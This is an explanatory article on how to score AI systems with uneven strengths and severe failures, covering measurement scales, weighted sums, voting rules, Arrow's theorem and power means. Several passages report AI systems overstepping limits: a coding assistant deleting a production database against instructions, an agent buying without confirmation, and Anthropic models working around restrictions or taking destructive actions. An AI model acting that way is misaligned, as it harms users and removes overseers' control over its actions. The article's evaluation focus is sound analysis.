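# Separate versus holistic scoring of AI systems with distinct strengths and severe failures

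## What is the difference between separate and holistic scoring?

Evaluators test AI systems on many things, such as whether a system writes working code, invents references, or leaves a file alone when told to. The results are often uneven, and a system can excel at most of these things but fail badly at one that matters. Anyone buying, releasing or ranking that system must then decide how much the failure counts. They can keep the scores apart (separate scoring) or form one overall judgement (holistic scoring). If they keep the scores apart but need a single answer, they also need a way to combine them. Teachers and psychologists who study hiring have argued over the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

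Developers now report both strengths and failures in their own systems. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, meaning roughly that the model's behaviour came closest to what its developers intended, but added that it sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to a task. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a system reads), but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes more clear-cut failures by agents, systems that act through software tools, that internal assessments had rated as capable. Replit's AI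 assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

### Attributes, profiles and composite scores

An *attribute* is one thing evaluators score a system on. It may be a capability, such as coding, or a defect, such as fabricating citations. A system's *profile* is the list of its scores on all attributes before anyone combines them. A *severe failure* is one harmful enough that it alone could rule out a use of the system.

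In *separate scoring*, the rater scores each attribute on its own before reaching any overall verdict. Teachers call this analytic scoring. In a *holistic judgement*, the rater forms one overall rating mentally, with no stated rule for combining attributes. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, count a judgement as holistic even when the rater can explain the reasoning, as long as the rater combined the attributes mentally. An *aggregation rule* is a stated formula or procedure that turns a profile into one score, rank or verdict. A numerical result is called a *composite score*.

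Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reported both a profile and a composite score in *A Definition of AGI*. They wanted to measure how close AI systems had come to artificial general intelligence, which they define as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, scored each out of 10, and added the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 10 for mathematics, 10 for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Its total was 57%, against 27% for the older GPT-4. The total shows how far the newer model had come, but not that one of its ten scores was zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90% and still be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile as well.

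### A face classifier with 90% accuracy

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, uses a system that classified faces as male or female to show how an overall score can hide uneven performance. The system was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time.

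The figures come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The system in the *Science* article was Face++, made by a Chinese company. The other two classifiers had the same problem.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Error on darker-skinned women | Error on lighter-skinned men |
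|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru point out that a company might use the first column alone to justify selling a classifier. That column also depends heavily on who is in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an existing face dataset. Applying Face++'s error rates for the four groups (darker- and lighter-skinned women and men) to the mix in IJB-A lowers its overall error from about 10% to roughly 3%, even though its error rate on darker-skinned women stays the same.

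Burnell and colleagues found the same loss of information elsewhere. One AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six human radiologists, yet it missed some cancers that all six had detected. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, averaged scores across tasks, so understanding sports counted as much as causal reasoning. Readers usually could not examine the results behind such averages, because only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, according to one analysis the article cites. Burnell and colleagues recommend publishing breakdowns and the results on every test item, and explaining any decision to aggregate.

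According to the article, breakdowns also have drawbacks. Someone has to label the test items, and splitting the data into small groups makes it easier to mistake noise for a weakness. On this view, how much detail is worth having depends on how serious a failure would be.

### Two choices, not one

The phrase "separate versus holistic" conflates two decisions. An evaluator decides whether to rate each attribute separately and, if so, whether to combine the ratings with a formula, have a person weigh them, or leave them uncombined.

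| | A formula combines | A person combines | Nobody combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator rates each attribute** | Composite score, such as a total out of 100 | Overall judgement made with the profile in view | Profile alone |
| **Evaluator does not rate each attribute** | Nothing for the formula to work on | Overall judgement straight from the evidence | Description without scores |

Holistic judgement appears in both rows of the middle column, so it is not the opposite of separate scoring. An evaluator can do both, in that order.

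Most of the psychological research is about how people combine information. Meijer and colleagues stress that holistic and "mechanical" methods differ in this respect, not in the kind of information they use. A formula can include an interviewer's subjective impression once the interviewer has put a number on it. Meijer and colleagues' example of a successful simple formula is the Apgar score, for which a newborn gets 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs such as heart rate and muscle tone. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 17 studies that compared formulas with human judges at predicting how applicants would do at work or in education. The judges did worse, even when they were experts who knew the jobs and organisations in question. For job performance, using a formula improved prediction by more than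 50%. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

This evidence is strong for hiring, but it probably applies only partly to AI evaluation. The researchers could check each prediction against how the person later performed. An AI system may have no comparable outcome to check, and a formula that predicts average performance well could still predict rare, severe failures poorly.

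*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found in 1956, while serving in the Israeli Army, that interviewers' holistic ratings of recruits predicted success poorly. He replaced them with separate scores on six attributes, including punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive evaluation from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the interviewer had scored the six attributes was also useful, and the average and this rating together predicted performance best.

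The article recommends a similar routine for company boards. Members rate each aspect of a proposed acquisition on its own evidence, look at all the ratings together, and only then discuss the deal as a whole and vote, without giving the ratings fixed weights. The routine is partly meant to limit the halo effect, the tendency of an overall impression to influence the ratings of separate attributes. If a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud turns up, the discussion ends.

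Some procedures mix formula and judgement more closely. In mechanical synthesis, as Meijer and colleagues call it, the judge's overall impression is scored and added to the other scores. A job candidate with scores of 4, 5, 3 and 3 has 15 points, and an overall impression of 3 raises the total to 18. In holistic synthesis, a person may change the result after the formula is applied. Meijer and colleagues expect this method to be more popular with decision makers but less accurate.

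The labels "analytic" and "holistic" do little to distinguish these procedures. In Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide for teachers, an analytic rubric is one in which the teacher scores each part independently and adds up the scores. Jönsson and Balan, in *Agreement Between Different Grading Models*, also call their model analytic, but there the teachers grade individual assignments and use those grades to inform their own final judgement, rather than applying a formula. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* cites literature reviews that found both labels used inconsistently, and favours treating them as the ends of a continuum. In AI, "holistic" often just means broad. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, offer a "holistic performance profile" of twelve separate metrics, which is separate scoring in the terms used here.

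Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that grading schemes with explicit criteria fail to capture the full complexity of judging student work and can distort the grades. The paper also argues that these schemes have a weaker theoretical foundation than people commonly suppose, and that holistic appraisal deserves further study. In scoring an AI system, for example, an overall judge might notice a failure that nobody thought to list as an attribute, while a formula based only on the listed attributes would miss it.

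### Missing capabilities and harmful defects

GPT-5's zero for memory storage is a missing capability, while Replit's deleted database is a harmful defect, meaning that the system did something it should not have done. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and calls the tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, "propensities". The paper proposes measuring capabilities by placing a system on the range of human performance in each of ten mental faculties and presenting the result as a "cognitive profile". It leaves a full account of propensities to other work, but calls that account critical for decisions about deployment.

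Users can often work around a missing capability once they know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe practitioners making up for a model's lack of lasting memory by feeding it very long inputs, which is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A defect is harder to plan for because it can appear in the middle of work the system otherwise does well.

Greater capability can also make a defect more dangerous. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. The company judged that the model was its best-aligned but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, according to a passage of the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. A poor safety score may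 therefore be more worrying when the coding score is high.

The line between a missing capability and a defect is sometimes blurry. Hendrycks and colleagues classify hallucination, the confident production of false information, as a lack of precision in memory retrieval. A lawyer who has just cited a case that the system made up would more likely see it as a defect. A missing capability can also be severe. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reliability depends on identifying hazards quickly as well as correctly.

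### How bad and how often

A low safety score can mean that a system often does something slightly wrong or that it occasionally does something terrible. Rabanser and colleagues measure the two separately. Their compliance score is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule. Their harm score looks only at the tasks in which it does break one, and rates the worst violation in each as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1.0 (high). They then define safety as

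safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

Suppose one agent commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 20% of its tasks, and another commits a grave violation (severity 1.0) in 5%. Both have a safety score of 0.95, since 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 1 − 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.95. Most people would prefer one to the other, but only the separate figures for violation rate and severity show how they differ. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

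Mythos Preview seems to have been closer to the second agent. In a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic described unprecedented reliability along with rare failures in which the model took actions the company found "quite concerning".

Whether a failure is severe also depends on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks the work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it works unattended.

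### Systems A, B and C

Three invented systems serve as a simple example of the problem. Each is scored from 0 to 1 on three capabilities and on safety, and higher is better.

| System | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Capability 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

System A is close to perfect at everything except safety, where its score of 0.05 represents a severe failure. System B is middling at everything. System C is more capable than B but slightly less safe.

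No system beats another on every attribute. A ranks first on all three capabilities and last on safety, B ranks last on the capabilities and first on safety, and C ranks second on everything. Anyone who ranks the systems overall has to decide, by formula or by judgment, how much safety a given amount of capability is worth, and common aggregation rules produce different winners. An evaluator who publishes only the profiles leaves that decision to the reader, and a buyer who can take only one system still has to make it.

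## When is it meaningful to combine scores at all?

Ranking systems A, B and C means doing arithmetic on their scores, but the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of how to number the scores rather than on how the systems behave. Measurement theory, which studies how numbers represent things, has a test for whether it does.

### What the numbers record

In 1932 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and after seven years its members still disagreed. Their test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they record. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*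 (Perrier, 2025) gives an example of each kind from AI.

| Scale | Permitted changes | What the numbers record | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Sameness and difference | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Order | Position on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Order and the size of differences | Capability score from item response theory |
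| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Order, differences and ratios | Training time, energy use |

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. The zero point of the resulting score is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Energy use has a true zero, so 20 kilowatt-hours is twice 10 kilowatt-hours whatever the unit.

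On this view, a conclusion is meaningful only if it holds under every permitted change of numbering. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate measures of length. A conclusion that held only in inches would reflect the choice of unit rather than length itself.

### Renumbering the levels of harm

Suppose testers grade incidents from 1 (trivial) to 4 (catastrophic). System X has two incidents at level 3. System Y has one at level 1 and one at level 4. X's average is 3 and Y's is 2.5, so Y looks safer. But if the levels only rank severity, the testers could equally have numbered them 1, 2, 3 and 10. X's average would still be 3, but Y's would be 5.5, so X would look safer even though the incidents are the same.

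Y ranks worse whenever the step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than the step from level 1 to level 3. Numbering the levels 1 to 4 makes the step from 3 to 4 half as large as the step from 1 to 3, though perhaps nobody chose that ratio.

Some comparisons hold under any renumbering of the levels. Y's worst incident is worse than X's, and X has more incidents at level 3 or above. The first comparison favours X and the second favours Y, so the test does not settle which system is safer. Someone still has to judge how much worse level 4 is than level 3, and a plain average hides that judgement.

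An interval scale has no such problem. Multiplying every score by 2 and adding 5 does the same to every average, so the averages stay in the same order.

The safety formula of Rabanser and colleagues needs even more than an interval scale, because it multiplies by severity. It gives the agent with frequent minor violations the same score as the one with rare grave violations only because it counts a grave violation as exactly four times as bad as a minor one. If a grave violation is ten times as bad, a minor one has a severity of 0.1, and the first agent's score rises from 0.95 to 0.98 while the other's stays the same.

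Psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time, and Stevens himself thought that banning the practice would probably serve no good purpose because it often led to fruitful results. But he added that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. His defence is probably weakest for severe failures, since the step from a leaked email address to a death is enormous. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, note that nobody had worked out when surviving permitted changes of scale is an adequate criterion of meaningfulness. So failing this test is a strong warning about a conclusion, but perhaps not always a reason to reject it.

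### Severity scales in AI safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which leave severity out. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, industry standards or a company's usage policy. The others relied on the developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Often nobody had established whether neighbouring levels were equally far apart. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers state whether their levels rise in equal steps, grow by a power law, or mark thresholds of catastrophe.

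Their own benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to US teenagers in mental-health scenarios, starts from a clinical scale with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. After consulting experts, they changed the values of these levels to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Two cases at level 2 originally counted for more than one at level 3 (4 against 3), but now they count for less (0.8 against 1). The new values are still a judgement, but other researchers can see them, dispute them and try different ones.

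A score with decimals may still be only ordinal. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score, say from 0.48 to 0.23, need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. A few harms, however, have units that can be added. For copyright infringement, Yu and colleagues multiplied a model's failure rate by estimates of how often users make such requests, how often infringement leads to a lawsuit, and how much courts award. They estimated a liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform, which they offer only as an order of magnitude. Most harms cannot be priced this way. Where there is no defensible scale, Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, advises evaluators to keep the classes of hazard separate.

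### When preferences justify a sum

Having a good scale for every attribute does not by itself justify adding a coding score to a safety score. One member of the British committee called numerical laws of sensation meaningless until someone could say what it means to add sensations. We can add two lengths by laying rods end to end, but we can't do this with two feelings of loudness, and it is no clearer what adding coding skill to safety would mean.

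R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found a way round this in 1964, with the theory of additive conjoint measurement. It starts from comparisons between whole profiles. Suppose a buyer can say, for any two combinations of coding (c) and safety (s), which is better. Luce and Tukey worked out when there are scales f and g such that

profile (c, s) is at least as good as profile (c′, s′) exactly when f(c) + g(s) ≥ f(c′) + g(s′).

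If such scales exist, the sum is just a compact record of the buyer's preferences, and nobody had to add anything physically. The buyer's preferences must meet several conditions:

- **Independence.** If better coding is preferable at one level of safety, it is preferable at every level, and likewise for safety.
- **Double cancellation.** Suppose the buyer would accept a drop in safety from high to medium for a rise in coding from medium to high, and a drop in safety from medium to low for a rise in coding from low to medium. Then the buyer must also prefer high coding with low safety to low coding with high safety.
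- **No infinite gaps.** Enough small gains on one attribute can always outweigh a given loss on the other.

As a technical condition, the scores must also vary finely enough for a change on one attribute to match a change on the other. When all these conditions hold, f and g are interval scales with a shared unit, even though the buyer gave only an order. Narens and Luce call conjoint measurement perhaps the clearest demonstration that measurement does not depend on physical addition.

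Concern about severe failures can lead buyers to violate each of these conditions. A buyer who rejects every system below a safety floor, no matter how well those systems code, violates independence, because coding matters only above the floor. A buyer violates double cancellation by accepting both of the small trades but refusing the high-coding, low-safety system because coding skill makes an unsafe system more dangerous. A buyer who puts any gain in safety ahead of any gain in coding violates the condition that rules out infinite gaps.

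For three or more attributes, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* uses a condition called preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the buyer's preferences among profiles that differ only in that group stay the same whatever the other scores are. If this holds for every group, and some technical conditions hold too, the value of a profile is a weighted sum:

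v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v turns the score on one attribute into a value between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight. The condition can fail in ordinary cases. For example, a law firm might give up a lot of writing quality for fewer fabricated citations, but much less if the system also links every citation to its source, because a clerk can then check each one in seconds.

The discussion so far concerns one buyer's preferences. A public leaderboard serves many buyers, who may disagree about the weights even if each has a valid additive formula.

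### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, a weight sets how much of one attribute makes up for a loss on another, so it depends on the units. Changing accuracy from a fraction to a percentage, for example, requires dividing its weight by 100 to keep the same ranking. People tend to read weights as degrees of importance, but a 50% weight on safety doesn't by itself mean that safety matters as much as everything else together.

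The units can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose a ranking gives equal weight to coding and rule-following, and rescales both so that the best system tested gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Coding scores range from 40 to 90 points, and rates of rule-breaking from 0% to 2%. System P scores 90 points and breaks rules in 2% of tasks, while system Q scores 60 points and never breaks a rule. After rescaling, P gets 1 for coding and 0 for rule-following, and Q gets 0.4 and 1, so Q ranks higher with an average of 0.7 to P's 0.5.

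Then someone enters a system that is middling at coding and breaks rules in 20% of its tasks. P's obedience score rises from 0 to 0.9, and P now wins by 0.95 to 0.7. The weights are still 50% each, but one percentage point of rule-breaking now lowers the combined score by as much as losing 2.5 points of coding, down from 25.

Reynolds, following Keeney and Raiffa, treats weights as preferences that depend on the range of scores, not as measures of how important a subject is. Even with equal weights, an attribute on which systems differ widely will affect the ranking more than one on which they are close. The question of whether safety is more important than coding therefore has no useful answer on its own. A buyer can set the weight by deciding, for example, how many points of coding they would give up to cut rule-breaking from 2% to 1%.

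### When attributes interact

A buyer often does not know exactly what a system will do, so the choice is between gambles. Suppose a buyer can pick one of two:

- an even chance of a system that is both capable and safe, or one that is neither;
- an even chance of a system that is capable but unsafe, or one that is safe but incapable.

Each gamble gives a 50% chance of capability and a 50% chance of safety. Under a weighted sum they have the same expected value, so the buyer should not care which to take. But a buyer with no use for a capable but unsafe system, or for a safe but useless one, will prefer the gamble that might deliver both. For that buyer, the value of capability depends on safety and vice versa, so a sum is the wrong formula.

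Keeney and Raiffa's alternative requires a weaker condition called mutual utility independence: the buyer's preferences among gambles on some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. The utility of a profile, u, then follows either the sum or a multiplicative formula:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each u on the right is the utility of one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each k is the overall utility of a profile that is perfect on that attribute and worst on all the others. K measures the interaction. With two attributes the formula becomes

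u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

If K is zero, this is the ordinary sum. If K is positive, strength on one attribute is worth more when the other is strong too. If K is negative, the attributes partly replace each other, as two safeguards against the same failure might.

If k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, then K = 15 and u = 0.2u₁ + 0.2u₂ + 0.6u₁u₂. A system with 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for safety gets 0.25, while one with 0.5 for both gets 0.35. An equally weighted sum would give each system 0.5. The gamble that might deliver both has an expected utility of 0.5, while the gamble that delivers exactly one has an expected utility of 0.2.

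The multiplicative form is less strict about severe failures than it may sound. With these constants, a perfectly capable system with zero for safety still gets 0.2. Only if both constants shrink to zero does the formula become the plain product u₁ × u₂, in which a single zero is fatal. (The square root of that product is the geometric mean, which belongs to a family of averages called power means.)

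Neither formula suits the interaction that worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview, whose skill at hacking made it better at getting round restrictions. In both formulas, more capability never lowers the score. An evaluator who thinks more skill makes an unsafe system worse would have to redefine the attributes, for instance by scoring the harm a system is likely to do instead of its tendency to misbehave.

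### Common units and acceptable trades

A weighted sum rests on two separate assumptions, which Reynolds calls commensurability and compensability. Scores are commensurable if differences in them have a common meaning, so that adding them makes sense. They are compensable if, for the purpose at hand, a gain on one may make up for a failure on another. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 establishes neither. As Reynolds notes, a change of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy is not equivalent to a change of 0.10 in the probability of a defect.

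Two scores can share a unit even when a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on the other. The face classifiers' error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men are both shares of people misclassified, so averaging them is mathematically valid. A buyer may still decide that a low rate for the men doesn't make up for a high rate for the women. Likewise, in Reynolds's example of a legal research tool, correct text elsewhere in a memo cannot offset a citation that leads nowhere.

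People also make trades between things that have no common unit. Someone can choose between a job with higher pay and a job with more holiday, and a series of such choices reveals that person's exchange rate between pay and holiday. Conjoint measurement is based on this idea. But the rate reflects that person's preferences, so an evaluator cannot work it out from the scores.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give AI capabilities a common unit. They rate each test question by p, the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

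level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2, whether the question tests reasoning or knowledge. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have a language model extrapolate from people who took tests such as PISA, the OECD's international school assessment, using details such as their age and education. They estimate B separately for each capability. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems score higher on knowledge, relative to people, than on other capabilities.

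If the extrapolation is sound, this method lets us compare capabilities by how rare they are among humans. But rarity differs from value, since a buyer may have no use for a skill that one person in a thousand has. The method also seems ill-suited to harmful defects, because the harm from deleting a production database doesn't depend on how many people could do it.

### Voting instead of adding

Combining ranks instead of scores seems to avoid the problem of units. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that adding performance to computational efficiency requires a way to convert one into the other, whereas ranking systems on each requires only knowing which system does better. It treats every task or criterion as a voter and offers eight voting rules for combining the rankings.

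The most obvious rule is majority voting, in which one system beats another if it does better on more attributes. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using three older language models and the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It compares the models on accuracy, where higher is better, and on time and output length, where lower is better.

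| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Gordienko and colleagues searched for similar cycles among sets of three metrics and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

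The Borda rule avoids cycles by giving each system points for its rank on each attribute and adding them up. But adding a third system can reverse the order of two others. Gordienko and colleagues used this rule to rank 15 models on world history questions, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth, although neither model's results had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

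### Arrow's theorem

These are examples of a general difficulty that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns five things one might want from a rule that turns the rankings on separate attributes into an overall ranking:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If one system is ahead of another on every attribute, it is ahead overall.
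- The overall order of two systems depends only on how each attribute orders those two.
- No single attribute always decides the result.

With three or more systems and at least two attributes, no rule can satisfy all five conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, and under the Borda rule the order of two systems can depend on a third.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked on GLUE, a leaderboard of 30 systems for language tasks. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and repeated this 50 times. The existing order changed about eight times per run under the Borda rule, about three times under Copeland's rule, which ranks systems by majority wins minus majority losses, and never under the ordinary mean.

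The mean avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of the gaps between scores, which Arrow's setting excludes. But adding those gaps makes sense only if they share a common unit, so an evaluator has to justify that unit or give up one of Arrow's five conditions. Rescaling scores to the range of systems tested, as in the example of P and Q, assumes a common unit, and new entrants can still reverse the order.

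Gordienko and colleagues give up the condition that the rule must work for every combination of rankings, on the grounds that real metrics do not produce every combination. They show that majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions if the rankings have any one of three structures:

- **Single-peaked.** One can line up the models, for instance by size, so that every metric has a favourite somewhere along the line and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
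- **Group-separable.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that every metric ranks one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
- **Nearly unanimous.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

For single-peaked and group-separable rankings, the number of metrics must also be odd.

Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics checked on MMLU, 46.5% had at least one of these structures across all 57 subjects. Majority voting often works without them too. It gave a ranking free of cycles in about 94% of all individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Cycles never occurred with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 81% of the time.

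So the escape is most reliable when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when combining them is least controversial. None of the six metrics measured safety, and an uneven system by definition does well on some attributes and badly on others. The results also vary between benchmarks. On OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the three structures, though 40 still produced a consistent ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. Where there is no such winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

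### Last by a hair or by a catastrophe

Majority voting produces no cycle for systems A, B and C. It ranks them A, C, B because the three capabilities outnumber safety. The Borda rule, with two points for first place and one for second, also ranks A first despite its severe failure, giving A six points, C four and B two.

If A's safety score rose from 0.05 to 0.54, just under C's 0.55, A would still be last on safety and every vote would be the same. Voting rules use only the order of the scores, so a catastrophic safety score counts the same as one that is last by a hundredth of a point.

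Some rules give more weight to last places. The Threshold rule, one of the eight that Rofin and colleagues offer, first compares how often each system comes last, and it would rank C first because C never does. But A would lose to C in the same way if its safety score were 0.54 instead of 0.05. To account for that difference, an evaluator has to use the scores themselves and decide how much harm the gap represents.

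## How far does an average let strengths offset a severe failure?

An ordinary average uses the scores themselves, so it reflects whether a system came last on safety by a hundredth of a point or by a catastrophic margin. It also lets high scores elsewhere offset a catastrophic failure. Other averages allow less offsetting, and the common ones belong to a single family, the power means. All of them assume that the scores already share a meaningful scale.

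### The power means

For n scores above zero, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

A power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root of that average. With p = 1, it is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

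| Rule | p | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.738 | C, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.455 | 0.650 | 0.728 | C, B, A |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.173 | 0.650 | 0.717 | C, B, A |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0.050 | 0.650 | 0.550 | B, C, A |

System A, which scores 0.95 on three capabilities and 0.05 on safety, drops from second to last once the exponent p falls below about 0.62. The arithmetic mean divides the 0.90 gap between A's safety and its other scores by four, so the failure lowers A's average by only 0.225. The geometric mean depends on ratios. A's safety is one nineteenth of its other scores, and the fourth root of 19 is about 2.1, so A gets less than half of what it would get if its safety were also 0.95. The harmonic mean averages reciprocals, which are 20 for A's safety and about 1.05 for each capability, so the safety score almost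 determines the result alone. B scores 0.65 on everything, so its average is 0.65 for any p. C stays ahead of B until p falls to about −7.

If the scores are independent success rates, each of these means has a practical interpretation. The arithmetic mean is the chance of success on a task that needs one attribute picked at random. The geometric mean ranks systems by their chance of completing a task that needs all four, which is 4% for A, 18% for B and 28% for C. The harmonic mean ranks them by the average number of attempts they need to complete four steps if they can retry failures, which is about 23 for A and 6 for each of the others, with C slightly ahead. This suggests choosing the exponent based on how the work uses the attributes. But retrying a coding problem can solve it, while retrying doesn't restore a deleted database, so the interpretation suits missing capabilities better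 than harmful defects.

### The price of a small loss

Suppose a system loses a little on a weak attribute with score w and gains a little on a strong one with score t. Differentiating the power mean shows that a small change in a score s moves the mean in proportion to s^(p−1). To leave the mean unchanged, the gain must therefore be

gain = loss × (t/w)^(1−p).

For A, the ratio t/w of coding to safety is 0.95/0.05, or 19. To offset a loss in safety, the gain in coding must equal the loss under the arithmetic mean, but be 19 times as large under the geometric mean and 361 times as large under the harmonic mean. For C, with a best score of 0.85 and a safety score of 0.55, these multiples are 1, 1.5 and 2.4. So the exponent matters little when a system's scores are fairly even.

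These ratios hold only for very small changes, but the pattern is the same for larger ones. If A's safety score fell from 0.05 to 0.04, raising one capability score by 0.01 would restore its arithmetic mean, but even perfect scores on all three capabilities would not restore its geometric mean.

Even so, A does not need to become very safe to win. The next table gives the safety score A would need to tie with each of the others if its capabilities stayed the same.

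| Rule | Level with B (safety 0.65) | Level with C (safety 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Already ahead, even with 0 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.41 |

If a safety score of 0.25 still means that the system does something disastrous, the geometric mean puts a disastrous system ahead of B.

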